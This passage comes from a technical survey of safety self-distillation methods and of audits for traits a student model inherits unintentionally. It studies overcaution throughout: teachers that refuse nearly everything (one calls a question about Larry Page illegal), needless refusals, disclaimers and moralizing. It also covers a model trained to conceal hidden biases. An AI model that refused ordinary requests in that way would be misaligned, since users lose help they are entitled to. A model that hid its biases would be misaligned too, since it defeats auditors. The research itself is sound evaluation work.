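| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all tokens | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 |
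| Qwen3-4B, original | 71.4 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, all tokens | 94.2 | 4.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, EOPSA | 98.1 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 45.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all tokens | 75.6 | 5.4 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, EOPSA | 96.1 | 14.6 | 66.7 |

EOPSA made all three models safer and preserved more of their reasoning ability, although it trained on only four to seven tokens per answer instead of more than 600. The over-refusal rate fell slightly in the smallest model, but it rose in Qwen3-4B and nearly tripled in the DeepSeek model.

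The safety results may be somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues chose the 75% threshold after comparing four values on the same benchmarks. With a 25% threshold, Qwen3-1.7B gave safe answers 83.8% of the time, about the same as with ordinary self-distillation.

The mask contributed more than the length limit. In Qwen3-1.7B, the limit alone raised the safety score from 83.5% to 86.1% and left the reasoning score unchanged. The mask alone raised the safety score to 89.2% and the reasoning score by 0.7 points. A fixed limit of 512 tokens gave a safety score of 85.1%, so adjusting the limit during training added only one point.

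### Can a word list separate style from safety?

Three people sorted 600 token pairs into the six classes, and the word lists matched their majority judgment 95% of the time on whether a pair concerned safety. But the annotators followed the same written definitions that produced the lists, so the match shows only that the lists apply those definitions consistently. It does not show that the definitions separate style from safety in what the student learns.

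Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on one class at a time, which is a better test. The reasoning column averages a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark.

| Class used in training | Tokens per answer | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 54.4 | 62.3 |
| Pivot | 0.3 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| Intent | 0.5 | 89.3 | 62.1 |
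| Risk | 1.1 | 83.9 | 61.9 |
| Function | 1.8 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Consistent | 115.2 | 79.3 | 60.5 |
| Other | 7.1 | 79.1 | 60.7 |

Training only on punctuation and grammatical words, which were supposed to be neutral, raised the safety score by 21 points. A safety prompt probably shifts many of the teacher's predictions in a common direction, so a student that learns some of these shifts also learns others. If so, training only on safety words could also teach the student the prompt's tone.

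The list is still useful. In a comparison with about 2% of tokens and a fixed length limit, training on positions from the list gave a safety score of 90.0%, compared with 85.3% for the positions with the largest divergence and 80.4% for positions chosen at random.

Word lists are a poor filter for disclaimers and moralizing, which share much of their vocabulary with justified refusals. The definition of the risk class gives "safety", "guidelines" and "sensitive" as typical words. Whether the student picks up a disclaimer could also depend on the disclaimer's first word. Suppose the student would end its answer about bleach where the teacher would add "However, please consult a professional." The pivot list contains "however", so the student learns to start the sentence. If the teacher would begin with "For your safety" instead, the first difference, "For", falls under "Other", and training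 ignores it.

Comparing only the most probable tokens also misses large changes in probability. If a safety prompt raises the chance of a refusal opening from 1% to 40%, a helpful opening may still be the most probable one for both models. EOPSA would then class the position as "Consistent" and ignore the change. Ignoring it is good if the request is harmless but bad if it is harmful.

Leaving certain words out of the loss may not preserve the student's use of them either. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, studied teachers that had access to worked solutions to mathematics problems. These teachers gave lower probabilities than the student to words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which can mark a change of mind. The researchers removed or reduced the loss wherever the student had written such a word. In four comparisons,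 each with a single training run, this changed the student's use of the words by between −0.3% and +1.1% and did not improve its accuracy.

A likely reason is that the loss compares whole distributions, so the teacher's low probability for "wait" still affected training where the student wrote another word. Removing the loss at each "consult a professional" may therefore not stop the student from writing it. Masking the first few tokens worked better for Shenfeld and colleagues, perhaps because the unwanted phrases usually began there.

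### An over-refusing teacher with a helpful student

SafeSteer, by Li and colleagues, restricts the loss by vocabulary instead of by position. Its teacher is a copy of the original model with a steering vector for refusal added to its activations. This teacher refuses almost everything. When a user asked who Larry Page is, one such teacher replied that it could not provide guidance on illegal or harmful activities.

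To choose which tokens to train on, Li and colleagues had the teacher refuse 160 harmless instructions. At each position in the first few tokens of a refusal, the 200 tokens whose probability the steering vector had raised most received one vote each. The 50 tokens with the most votes, including words such as "sorry" and "illegal", form the list $W$. The loss at every position of the student's answer is then

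$$\mathcal{L}_t=\sum_{v\in W}p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}.$$

This is reverse KL computed over only part of the vocabulary. The student trained on its own answers to just 100 harmful requests. Li and colleagues then gave 805 harmless instructions to the original model, the teacher and the student, and counted refusals by matching phrases.

| Model | Harmful answers, original → student (%) | Harmless instructions refused, original (%) | Refused, teacher (%) | Refused, student (%) |
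|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 → 0.9 | 2.2 | 96.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 → 1.5 | 1.4 | 94.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 → 4.1 | 2.1 | 100.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 → 3.5 | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

These students' refusal rate on harmless instructions rose by less than two percentage points at most. It would have risen far more if a student had to copy its teacher's caution as a whole. This result is consistent with the earlier argument that a student with zero loss matches its teacher, because that argument applies only to requests seen in training and to a loss computed over the whole vocabulary, and SafeSteer trains on no harmless requests.

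Each term of the loss is lowest when the student's probability for a token is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's, because the derivative, $\log(p_S/p_T)+1$, is zero there. The loss therefore doesn't require the student to match the teacher even on the 50 listed tokens. When Li and colleagues rescaled the probabilities so that the listed tokens formed a complete distribution, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, but its general ability score fell from 69.2% to 66.1%.

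The experiment doesn't show which part of the method prevented over-refusal. Li and colleagues also trained students with the loss over the whole vocabulary, but they compared these students only on mathematics and coding. The restriction helped on those tasks, raising Llama-3.2-3B's average from 41.1% to 44.9%. The students may also have avoided over-refusal because they trained briefly on harmful requests and could already tell most harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama-3-8B hardly became safer. The 805 instructions were mostly ordinary, so the students could still have become more cautious on borderline requests.

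The evidence shows at most that a student can learn from a teacher that refuses nearly everything and still not refuse ordinary requests. The teacher was steered instead of prompted, but it over-refused much more than a typical safety prompt would make it. EOPSA's results, however, show that restricting the loss to safety words is not enough to guarantee a helpful student.

A poor choice of words can also make the model more vulnerable to attacks. When Li and colleagues built the list from the original Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the steered teacher's refusals, it consisted mostly of paragraph breaks. After training on that list, the share of successful attacks on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

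### Contrasting two prompts

A developer can also compare a model's behavior under two prompts, so that whatever the prompts have in common doesn't affect the training signal. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a model each conversation twice, once with a description such as "harmless" attached to its next reply and once with "harmful". They always labeled the "harmless" answer as preferred, trained a preference model on the pairs, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They recommend wording the two prompts as similarly as possible to avoid unintended differences between the answers.

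Suppose a preference model judges answers only by whether they contain a disclaimer. If both prompts produce disclaimers 30% of the time, the preferred answer is the only one with a disclaimer as often as the rejected answer is, so the model learns no preference. But if the "harmful" prompt produces disclaimers only 2% of the time, the ratio between these two kinds of pair is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.98}{0.70\times0.02}=21.$$

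The preference model then learns to reward disclaimers strongly, and reinforcement learning could push their rate above the 30% that a student would reach through ordinary context distillation. Contrasting two prompts therefore removes habits that both produce, but it can amplify any habit that only the safety prompt produces. Using an opposite prompt is especially risky because a model told to be harmful has little reason to add disclaimers.

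Yang and colleagues' results include a possible case of such amplification. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, a model trained with ordinary context distillation answered "The light bulb," while the model trained on contrasting "helpful" and "unhelpful" prompts wrote about 130 words. The extra length isn't necessarily a side effect, since people may want the longer answer, but the contrast clearly did not hold length constant. Human raters found the contrast-trained models much more helpful than the context-distilled ones on requests for help, and about equally harmless on offensive conversations. The answer treated as preferred can also be the worse one. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) therefore adds a score for the quality of each answer.

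Recent methods apply contrast to individual tokens. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, gave one copy of a model a correct solution to each problem and another copy an incorrect one. In the reverse-KL version of their method, a token $y_t$ in the student's answer gets the score

$$A_t=\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_+(y_t)}{p_-(y_t)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two teachers' probabilities. A token that both find equally likely gets a score of zero.

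In mathematics, training toward the teacher with the correct solution made answers shorter without improving test scores. Training away from the teacher with the incorrect solution made answers longer until they hit the length limit and accuracy collapsed. Combining the two improved accuracy while length grew only gradually. *RLCSD* (2026) also reports that contrast reduces premature shortening and makes training more stable.

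Another result from Baumann and colleagues shows the limits of cancellation. In a word puzzle, they removed the reasoning traces from both the correct and the incorrect solutions. Because both teachers lacked traces, the effect should have canceled, but the student's reasoning shrank from about 6,000 tokens to 1,200. When the solutions kept their traces, it grew to about 12,800. Cancellation requires both prompts to change each token's probability by the same factor, and prompts can share a feature without doing so. The experiments also used a different divergence from the one behind the formula, so the formula only approximates the training signal.

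The best prompt to contrast with a safety prompt would probably have the same length, format and cautious tone but unrelated rules. A prompt with the opposite style would be a bad choice. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that bans disclaimers, double-checking and visible deliberation. If a developer contrasted a safety policy with that prompt, disclaimers would appear mainly under the safety policy, and training would reinforce them.

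### A penalty for leaving the original model

Instead of choosing which differences to ignore, a developer can add a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{harmful}}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{harmless}}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term trains the student to imitate the safety-prompted teacher, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes it for moving away from the original model $p_0$. If the student can tell the two kinds of request apart, both terms can be small at once.

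A trade-off arises when it cannot. Suppose a student treats a group of harmful requests and an equally large group of harmless ones alike, because they all mention household chemicals. The teacher refuses 95% of the harmful ones, and the original model refuses 1% of the harmless ones. The student's best single refusal rate is

$$r=\frac{0.95+0.01\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

The student refuses 76% of both kinds of request with $\beta=0.25$, 48% with $\beta=1$, and 20% with $\beta=4$. Adjusting the penalty therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the student has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of request. López-Ávila and colleagues largely achieved this on political subjects by applying such a penalty to harmless requests close to the harmful ones.

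The penalty can also reduce a specific habit, as it did with the goblin mentions that Zhao and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues used a more general penalty during reinforcement learning to discourage the model from moving far from its original behavior on any training request. Such a penalty can limit side effects but also limits the intended change. Applying it only to harmless requests avoids much of this conflict, though if a harmful request were mislabeled as harmless, the penalty would help preserve an unsafe answer.

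### Effects on hidden traits

Some of these methods might also reduce the transfer of traits through data with no visible connection to them. The most direct evidence comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that leaving divergence tokens out of the loss mostly removes the transfer of animal preferences. EOPSA might have a similar effect because it ignores neutral changes, such as replacing "approach" with "handle". But it keeps positions where the safety prompt has a strong effect, and any position that remains in the loss can still move a student toward a teacher that started from the same weights.

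SafeSteer's narrow loss could also limit hidden transfer. Li and colleagues compared their students' internal activations with the original models' on 300 ordinary requests. In a two-dimensional projection, the two sets overlapped almost completely, while the teacher's activations were clearly separate. With only two dimensions, the projection could miss a small but consistent shift toward caution.

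Contrasting the safety prompt's answers with those from a second prompt could remove a tone that both prompts share, even when the tone isn't visible in the answers. If students learn something like a steering vector, they would learn the difference between the two prompts' vectors, and any caution specific to the safety prompt would remain.

A KL penalty could counter a hidden trait if the harmless requests bring that trait out. A penalty on arithmetic questions, for example, would probably do little about excessive caution in medical answers. A penalty on the size of the weight changes is a different method, and it strengthened hidden transfer in experiments by Feng and colleagues.

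Liu et al. and Li et al. measured safety, refusals and general ability, so their results don't show whether either method reduces hidden transfer. A developer could test this by removing every visible refusal and disclaimer from a safety-prompted teacher's answers, then training one student on them with the ordinary loss and another with the restricted loss. If the restricted loss blocks the hidden transfer of caution, the student trained with it should refuse fewer borderline requests than the other student, and about as many as a neutral-prompt control.

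## Testing a student for changes nobody intended

Better data and a narrower loss can reduce side effects, but a developer still has to find out what the student learned. Comparing the student with the original model shows that something changed, but not why. To find the cause, the developer also needs to test the prompted teacher and a neutral-prompt control, which is a student trained on answers written without the safety prompt. The rates in this table are invented.

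| Behavior on harmless requests | Original model (%) | Prompted teacher (%) | Neutral-prompt control (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a disclaimer | 5 | 30 | 6 | 28 |
| Answers with a bulleted list | 20 | 21 | 35 | 36 |
| Refuses a borderline request | 4 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

The student copied its disclaimers from the teacher. The safety prompt made them common in the teacher's answers, and the control hardly uses them. The lists have little to do with the safety prompt, since the control writes almost as many. They may come from a filter that favored tidy answers. The student's refusals of borderline requests are the most worrying result, because the teacher rarely refuses such requests and a developer who tested only the teacher would have approved its answers. The student probably learned from refusals of harmful requests to refuse similar-looking requests too, as Kim and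 Kim's models did.

Writing $r$ for the rate of a behavior, with $0$, $N$ and $S$ for the original, the control and the student, the total change splits into two parts:

$$r_S-r_0=(r_N-r_0)+(r_S-r_N).$$

Part of each increase comes from training itself and the rest from the safety prompt. Training accounts for 1 point of the 23-point rise in disclaimers, and the prompt accounts for the other 22. For lists, training accounts for 15 of the 16 points.

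### Building the control

The control should have the same requests, number of answers, filters and training settings as the student. Harmful requests make this difficult, because without the safety prompt the original model may answer some of them harmfully, for example with a recipe for poisonous gas. If a safety filter removes those answers, the control trains on fewer harmful requests than the student, and some of the difference between the two will come from the missing requests. The developer can keep only the requests that were answered safely both with and without the prompt, but this drops the ones where the prompt mattered most.

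On-policy self-distillation needs a different control. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the student and has no prompt, the two make identical predictions, so the loss is zero and the student remains the original model. A more useful control gives the teacher an irrelevant text about as long as the safety prompt, such as a guide to formatting dates. This also shows whether the mere presence of a long prompt changes the student.

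One student and one control are not enough, because two runs of the same training can differ, as López-Ávila and colleagues found. Suppose the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. With three students and three controls, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 3.3 points. Collecting more answers from each model does not reduce this error. A gap of 5 points could then easily be due to chance.

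### How many answers to collect

The number of answers needed depends mostly on how rare the behavior is. To tell a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$, each model must write about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If the student writes a phrase in 2% of its answers and the control in 1%, the formula gives

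$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.0196+0.0099)}{0.01^2}\approx 2{,}300.$$

Telling a rate of 1.5% from 1% takes about 7,700 answers per model, while a few dozen are enough to tell 30% from 5%. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but a student that warns about bleach once will probably do so again when given the same request. It is therefore better to use 2,300 different requests than 230 requests answered ten times each.

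Testing many phrases requires more answers from each model. Among 20 phrases whose rates have not changed, a 5% significance threshold produces one false alarm on average. A developer can divide the threshold by 20 to correct for this, but then needs about 4,400 answers per model to distinguish a phrase rate of 2% from one of 1%.

### Letting a model propose the differences

Counting works only for behaviors that someone has thought of. OpenAI found its creature words partly because a safety researcher had happened to notice them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search for differences that nobody has listed beforehand. It compares a model before and after a change:

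1. Sort a large set of requests into groups on similar subjects.
2. Have both models answer every request under the same sampling settings.
3. For each group, show a strong language model 20 answers from each model and ask it to describe how they differ, in at most 100 words.
4. Give that description to another language model, along with new answers whose source is hidden. For each answer, it estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 which of the two models wrote it.
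5. Keep the description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance would, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.
6. Have a language model summarize the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

A description's quality is measured by its AUC, the probability that the scores put a random pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The correction in step 5, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the descriptions that pass. The test answers come from requests that the describing model never saw. In the case studies, each description cost about nine cents to produce and test.

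To check whether the method finds real changes, Pope and colleagues planted some. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a prompt with one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power, and compared it with the same model without the prompt. They used only requests about the subjects of the other 35 personas. In every run, at least one surviving description matched the planted persona, and on average 65% of the groups produced a match. A persona opposed to LGBTQ rights was the hardest to recover. Only 10% of its groups produced a match, apparently because the model seldom played it. Since these personas came from prompts, the experiment is close to comparing a safety-prompted teacher with the original model, but changes that reach a student through training could be weaker.

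Pope and colleagues then applied the method to a distilled model, comparing Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Of 135 descriptions based on statements about personality and values, 108 survived, with an average AUC of 0.74. As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on the subject. It also described itself more often as an AI without personal goals, favored human supervision, and rejected harm more consistently. Nobody had selected the traces to teach these attitudes. Pope and colleagues suggest that the attitudes came from DeepSeek's training on human feedback and passed to the student along with the reasoning.

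This is a plausible case of unintended inheritance, but the comparison had no control. This version of Llama-3.1-8B had not been trained as an assistant, so imitating almost any assistant might have had a similar effect. Training a second student on another assistant's answers would help separate the effects specific to DeepSeek from those of imitating any assistant.

Two other case studies show that the changes a test finds depend heavily on the requests it uses. After researchers edited ten facts in a Llama-3-8B model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania, its answers drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. For another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, no descriptions survived on the statements about personality, but an average of 10 out of 50 survived on requests to finish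 a sentence, where the model's answers had become vaguer and less accurate.

A developer would need to change several settings before using this method on a safety-distilled student. Pope and colleagues told the describing model to favor content over style, which makes stock phrases harder to find. They cut answers off at 112 tokens, so a closing "For your safety, please consult a professional" would often be lost. They also removed the reasoning traces, along with any unneeded safety deliberation in them.

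Rare habits are out of reach even with better settings. If a description concerns one phrase, its AUC is at most

$$0.5+\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1-p_2),$$

which is only 0.505 for a phrase that appears in 2% of one model's answers and 1% of the other's. By Pope and colleagues' own estimate, a test with 400 answers needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass the strictest threshold. The method is therefore good for finding common habits that nobody expected, and phrase counts are better for rare ones that somebody did.

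A description that passes testing can still be partly wrong. It often combines several differences, such as tone, length and caution, and passes if any one of them distinguishes the models. A developer who reads that the student "is more formal, warns more often and avoids details" should measure each of the three differences separately.

### Methods that find tokens and methods that find habits

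*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two automatic methods for model diffing, which means finding how two versions of a model differ in behavior or internals. Both methods need only the models' answers. In the LLM-based method, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, and the program groups similar differences and summarizes each group. In the other method, a separate model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many simple features, shows which features are more common in one model's answers than in the other's.

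The two methods were about equally accurate on new answers, but they described changes at different levels. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the LLM-based method detected the newer version's use of tables, while the autoencoder method detected more of the pipe and hyphen characters that form them. A direct count confirmed both results, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

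For a safety-distilled student, the autoencoder method should be better at finding a repeated word or a change in formatting, and the LLM-based method at finding vagueness, moralizing or changes in length. In another comparison, Kempf and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice. Its average answer fell from 496 tokens to 68, and only the LLM-based method reported the drop. Both methods found the harmful advice, a difference that applied to only 3.4% of the test requests but identified the right model every time it did. Needless refusals could follow a similar pattern, rare in ordinary use but almost always from the student, so a developer should not dismiss a difference just because it is rare.

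Neither method found the behavior planted in a Gemma model that had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Both detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never showed in the model's answers to their requests, few of which could have brought it out. A student that had become overcautious only about medicine could likewise seem unchanged in a sample of ordinary conversations. To catch such a change, the developer can add requests on each subject in the policy and on neighboring subjects.

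### Looking past the answers

A model's internal activations and token probabilities can reveal a change that its answers rarely show. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, feed random web text to a model before and after fine-tuning and average the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

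$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{after}}_j(x)-h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\big].$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation in the model's middle layer at position $j$ of text $x$. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any consistent difference is a change that now appears on any text. To interpret the difference, the researchers find which tokens it makes more likely. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations, much like a steering vector, and read what the model generates.

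This was tested on 33 models whose training was known. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an example of subliminal learning. The tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the difference was added and the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote one about a cozy coffee for cat lovers.

The researchers then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the training had been for. The agent could also ask the models five questions. A grader scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

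| What the agent had | Models whose broad training aim it identified (%) | Models scoring 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39 | 1 |

The agent identified the love of cats without asking any questions. This makes the method one of the more promising tests for hidden caution, because that caution might also be a constant shift in a student's activations.

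Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, called logits, instead of its activations. For each token $v$ after a text $x$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts, note the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and list the tokens that appear most often. This reveals changes that sampling would miss. If training raises a word's probability at some position from 0.001% to 0.01%, the word will still hardly ever appear there, but its log probability has risen by 2.3.

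Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had 52 hidden biases and had been further trained to conceal them. The biases concerned what reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes that include chocolate. A single pass over ordinary text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. However, the researchers matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without that list would know only that "chocolate" had become more likely, and would still have to find out when and why.

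The choice of text matters here too. Spanish and multilingual texts produced color words, which pointed to a bias about colors in Spanish answers, and a set of mathematics problems revealed a bias about odds. For a safety-distilled student, the developer could use household questions, medical questions and reasoning traces as well as web pages. The list might then contain "consult", "policy" or a heading from the safety prompt. Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens from a model trained on false facts about cake baking and Python comments. One group contained cake words, one contained coding words, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

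### Why narrow training is easier to read

These success rates probably overstate how well the methods would work on a typical safety-trained model. Most of the tested models were trained on thousands of examples about one thing, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the readable traces are a form of overfitting. In three trained models, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Training on a moderately wide subject left weaker traces, and broad training like ordinary chat tuning left few or none.

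Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5. Kocher and colleagues got more relevant tokens and higher grades with logit differences at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one.

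Safety distillation can fall anywhere in this range. A student trained only on refusals of harmful requests has seen narrow data, so the traces of its training may be easy to read. One trained mostly on ordinary requests, to prevent over-refusal, may show much less. Comparing either student with the original model would mainly show words about harm and refusal, which the developer already expects. Comparing it with the neutral-prompt control removes the effects of the requests and the training format, but not those of the intended policy, so the developer has to look for remaining differences on texts where no rule applies.

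Newer tools are meant to make such differences easier to read or detect. *Natural language autoencoders* are models trained to describe activations in words, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to the difference between two models. They performed worse than the activation-difference method on models trained on harmful advice, perhaps because their descriptions emphasized the format of the data over its subject. The researchers leave comparing models before and after safety training to future work.

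*Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a way to amplify a weak bias by distilling the suspect model into a cartridge, the kind of small trained memory that Laguna and colleagues studied. Petri, an automated auditor, detected a hidden animal preference in 37% of attempts on the suspect model and 70% after distillation into a cartridge. Another auditor's detection rate rose from 13% to 30%. Distilling into a LoRA or a full model instead made the preference harder to detect. A cartridge might similarly amplify a faint tendency toward caution, but it could also exaggerate one too weak to matter, so the developer should measure the strength of the tendency in the student itself.

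### Recovering a hidden trait from the training data

A developer can also examine the data before training a student. SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for a system prompt that makes a dataset probable. It keeps the model fixed, puts 128 trainable vectors where the system prompt would normally go, and adjusts them until the answers in the dataset become as probable as possible. The vectors are not readable, so SALVE gets the same model to put them into words by instructing it to repeat its system prompt. SALVE builds the prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions that best predict the data at each step.

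Hu and colleagues searched for the prompts behind number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Average loss on the data was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's actual prompt, and 0.437 with the recovered prompts, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. A strong language model that read examples and proposed prompts never named the animal in 20 runs. When the teacher was instead told to use only the digits 6 and 7, an effect visible in the data, the same language model mentioned those digits in all five of its runs. The search is therefore worth running for hidden traits, since reading the data is enough to find visible ones.

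The method was less reliable when the trait did not come from a prompt. With teachers steered by a vector, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, such a prompt was among the candidates, but the program chose one that fit the numbers better. When the researchers diluted the prompted teachers' data with unrelated numbers, the method began to name the animal at about the same level of dilution at which students began to prefer it.

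Hu and colleagues also tested the method on real preference data selected to encourage sycophancy or harmful behavior. For almost every model, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that let a language model guess the trait. Data selected at random almost always gave generic prompts, so the method seldom produced false positives. But the recovered prompts sometimes contained invented details, such as a warning about being judgmental about carbs in one prompt for sycophancy.

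A developer who distills a safety prompt already knows what the prompt was, and can ask a simpler question: how much of its influence remains after filtering? For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, let

$$g(x,y)=\log p_0(y\mid x,c)-\log p_0(y\mid x)$$

be the amount by which the safety prompt $c$ makes the answer more probable. The developer averages $g$ over the prompted teacher's answers that passed the filter, then subtracts its average over unprompted answers that passed the same filter for the same requests. In expectation, the result is the sum of the two KL divergences, forward and reverse, between the filtered sets. It is zero only if filtering has made them statistically identical.

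Suppose the answers that pass differ only in whether they contain "handle" or "approach", which are equally likely without the prompt, and the prompt doubles the odds of "handle". The result is then 0.116 nats, although no reader would see anything wrong. This calculation has not been tested as a method. It counts harmless changes of wording as well as harmful ones, and it does not predict what a student will learn, as Hu and colleagues' results with Llama students showed.

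A full search such as SALVE is more useful when the developer does not know everything that shaped the answers, for example when another company's model wrote them. It returns one prompt, so it will probably describe only the strongest effect. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) instead uses a model's activations on the training data to predict unintended behaviors before fine-tuning. The method evaluates the dataset as a whole, so it can flag a risky dataset but cannot identify which examples are responsible.

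### An audit plan for a safety-distilled student

Nobody has published a test of any of these methods on a student distilled from a safety-prompted teacher, so the plan below combines results from other settings.

1. *Before training*, compare the prompted teacher with the original model on ordinary, borderline and harmful requests. List the differences and decide which ones the policy calls for. Search the answers for references to the prompt, and measure how much of its influence remains after filtering.
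2. *During training*, produce at least three students and three neutral-prompt controls. Save copies along the way, because references to missing text can spread quickly after a slow start.
3. *Count the expected side effects* in all four kinds of model. Use a few thousand requests for rare phrases, keep the full answers and traces, and report refusals, warnings and length separately.
4. *Search for unexpected ones* by having a language model compare the student's answers with the control's. Then compare their logits and activations on ordinary text and on text about the policy's subjects.
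5. *Test every lead on new requests.* *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal features of different models, recommends the same order, with discovery first and rigorous validation afterward. If "consult" stands out in the logits, count how often the student sends users to a professional when the control does not.

The tests differ in what they can find:

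| Inherited behavior | Tests likely to catch it | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Borderline requests, with unsafe ones for comparison | Samples of ordinary conversations |
| Vague answers | A judge model that checks whether the answer contains the requested information | Searches for refusal phrases |
| Disclaimers and stock phrases | Phrase counts, logit differences | Comparisons that cut answers short |
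| Changes in length | Average length, LLM-based comparison | The autoencoder method |
| References to missing rules | Searches for "policy" and the prompt's own headings, in answers and traces | Benchmarks that score only correctness |
| Unneeded safety deliberation | Counts of safety sentences in traces on plain requests | Any test that removes the traces |
| Hidden caution | Borderline requests on subjects absent from training, activation differences | Phrase filters, inspection of single examples |

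Hidden caution is the hardest of these to establish, because a student also learns caution from visible refusals in its training data. To separate the two, the developer can train an extra student only on prompted answers that contain no refusal, warning or mention of a rule. An extra control is trained on unprompted answers to the same requests, passed through the same filter. If the extra student refuses more borderline requests than its control across several runs, the filter did not remove all of the prompt's influence. If it does not, the developer has ruled out only effects large enough for the test to detect. With 1,000 requests per model and a refusal rate near 5%, the smallest detectable increase is about 3 percentage points.
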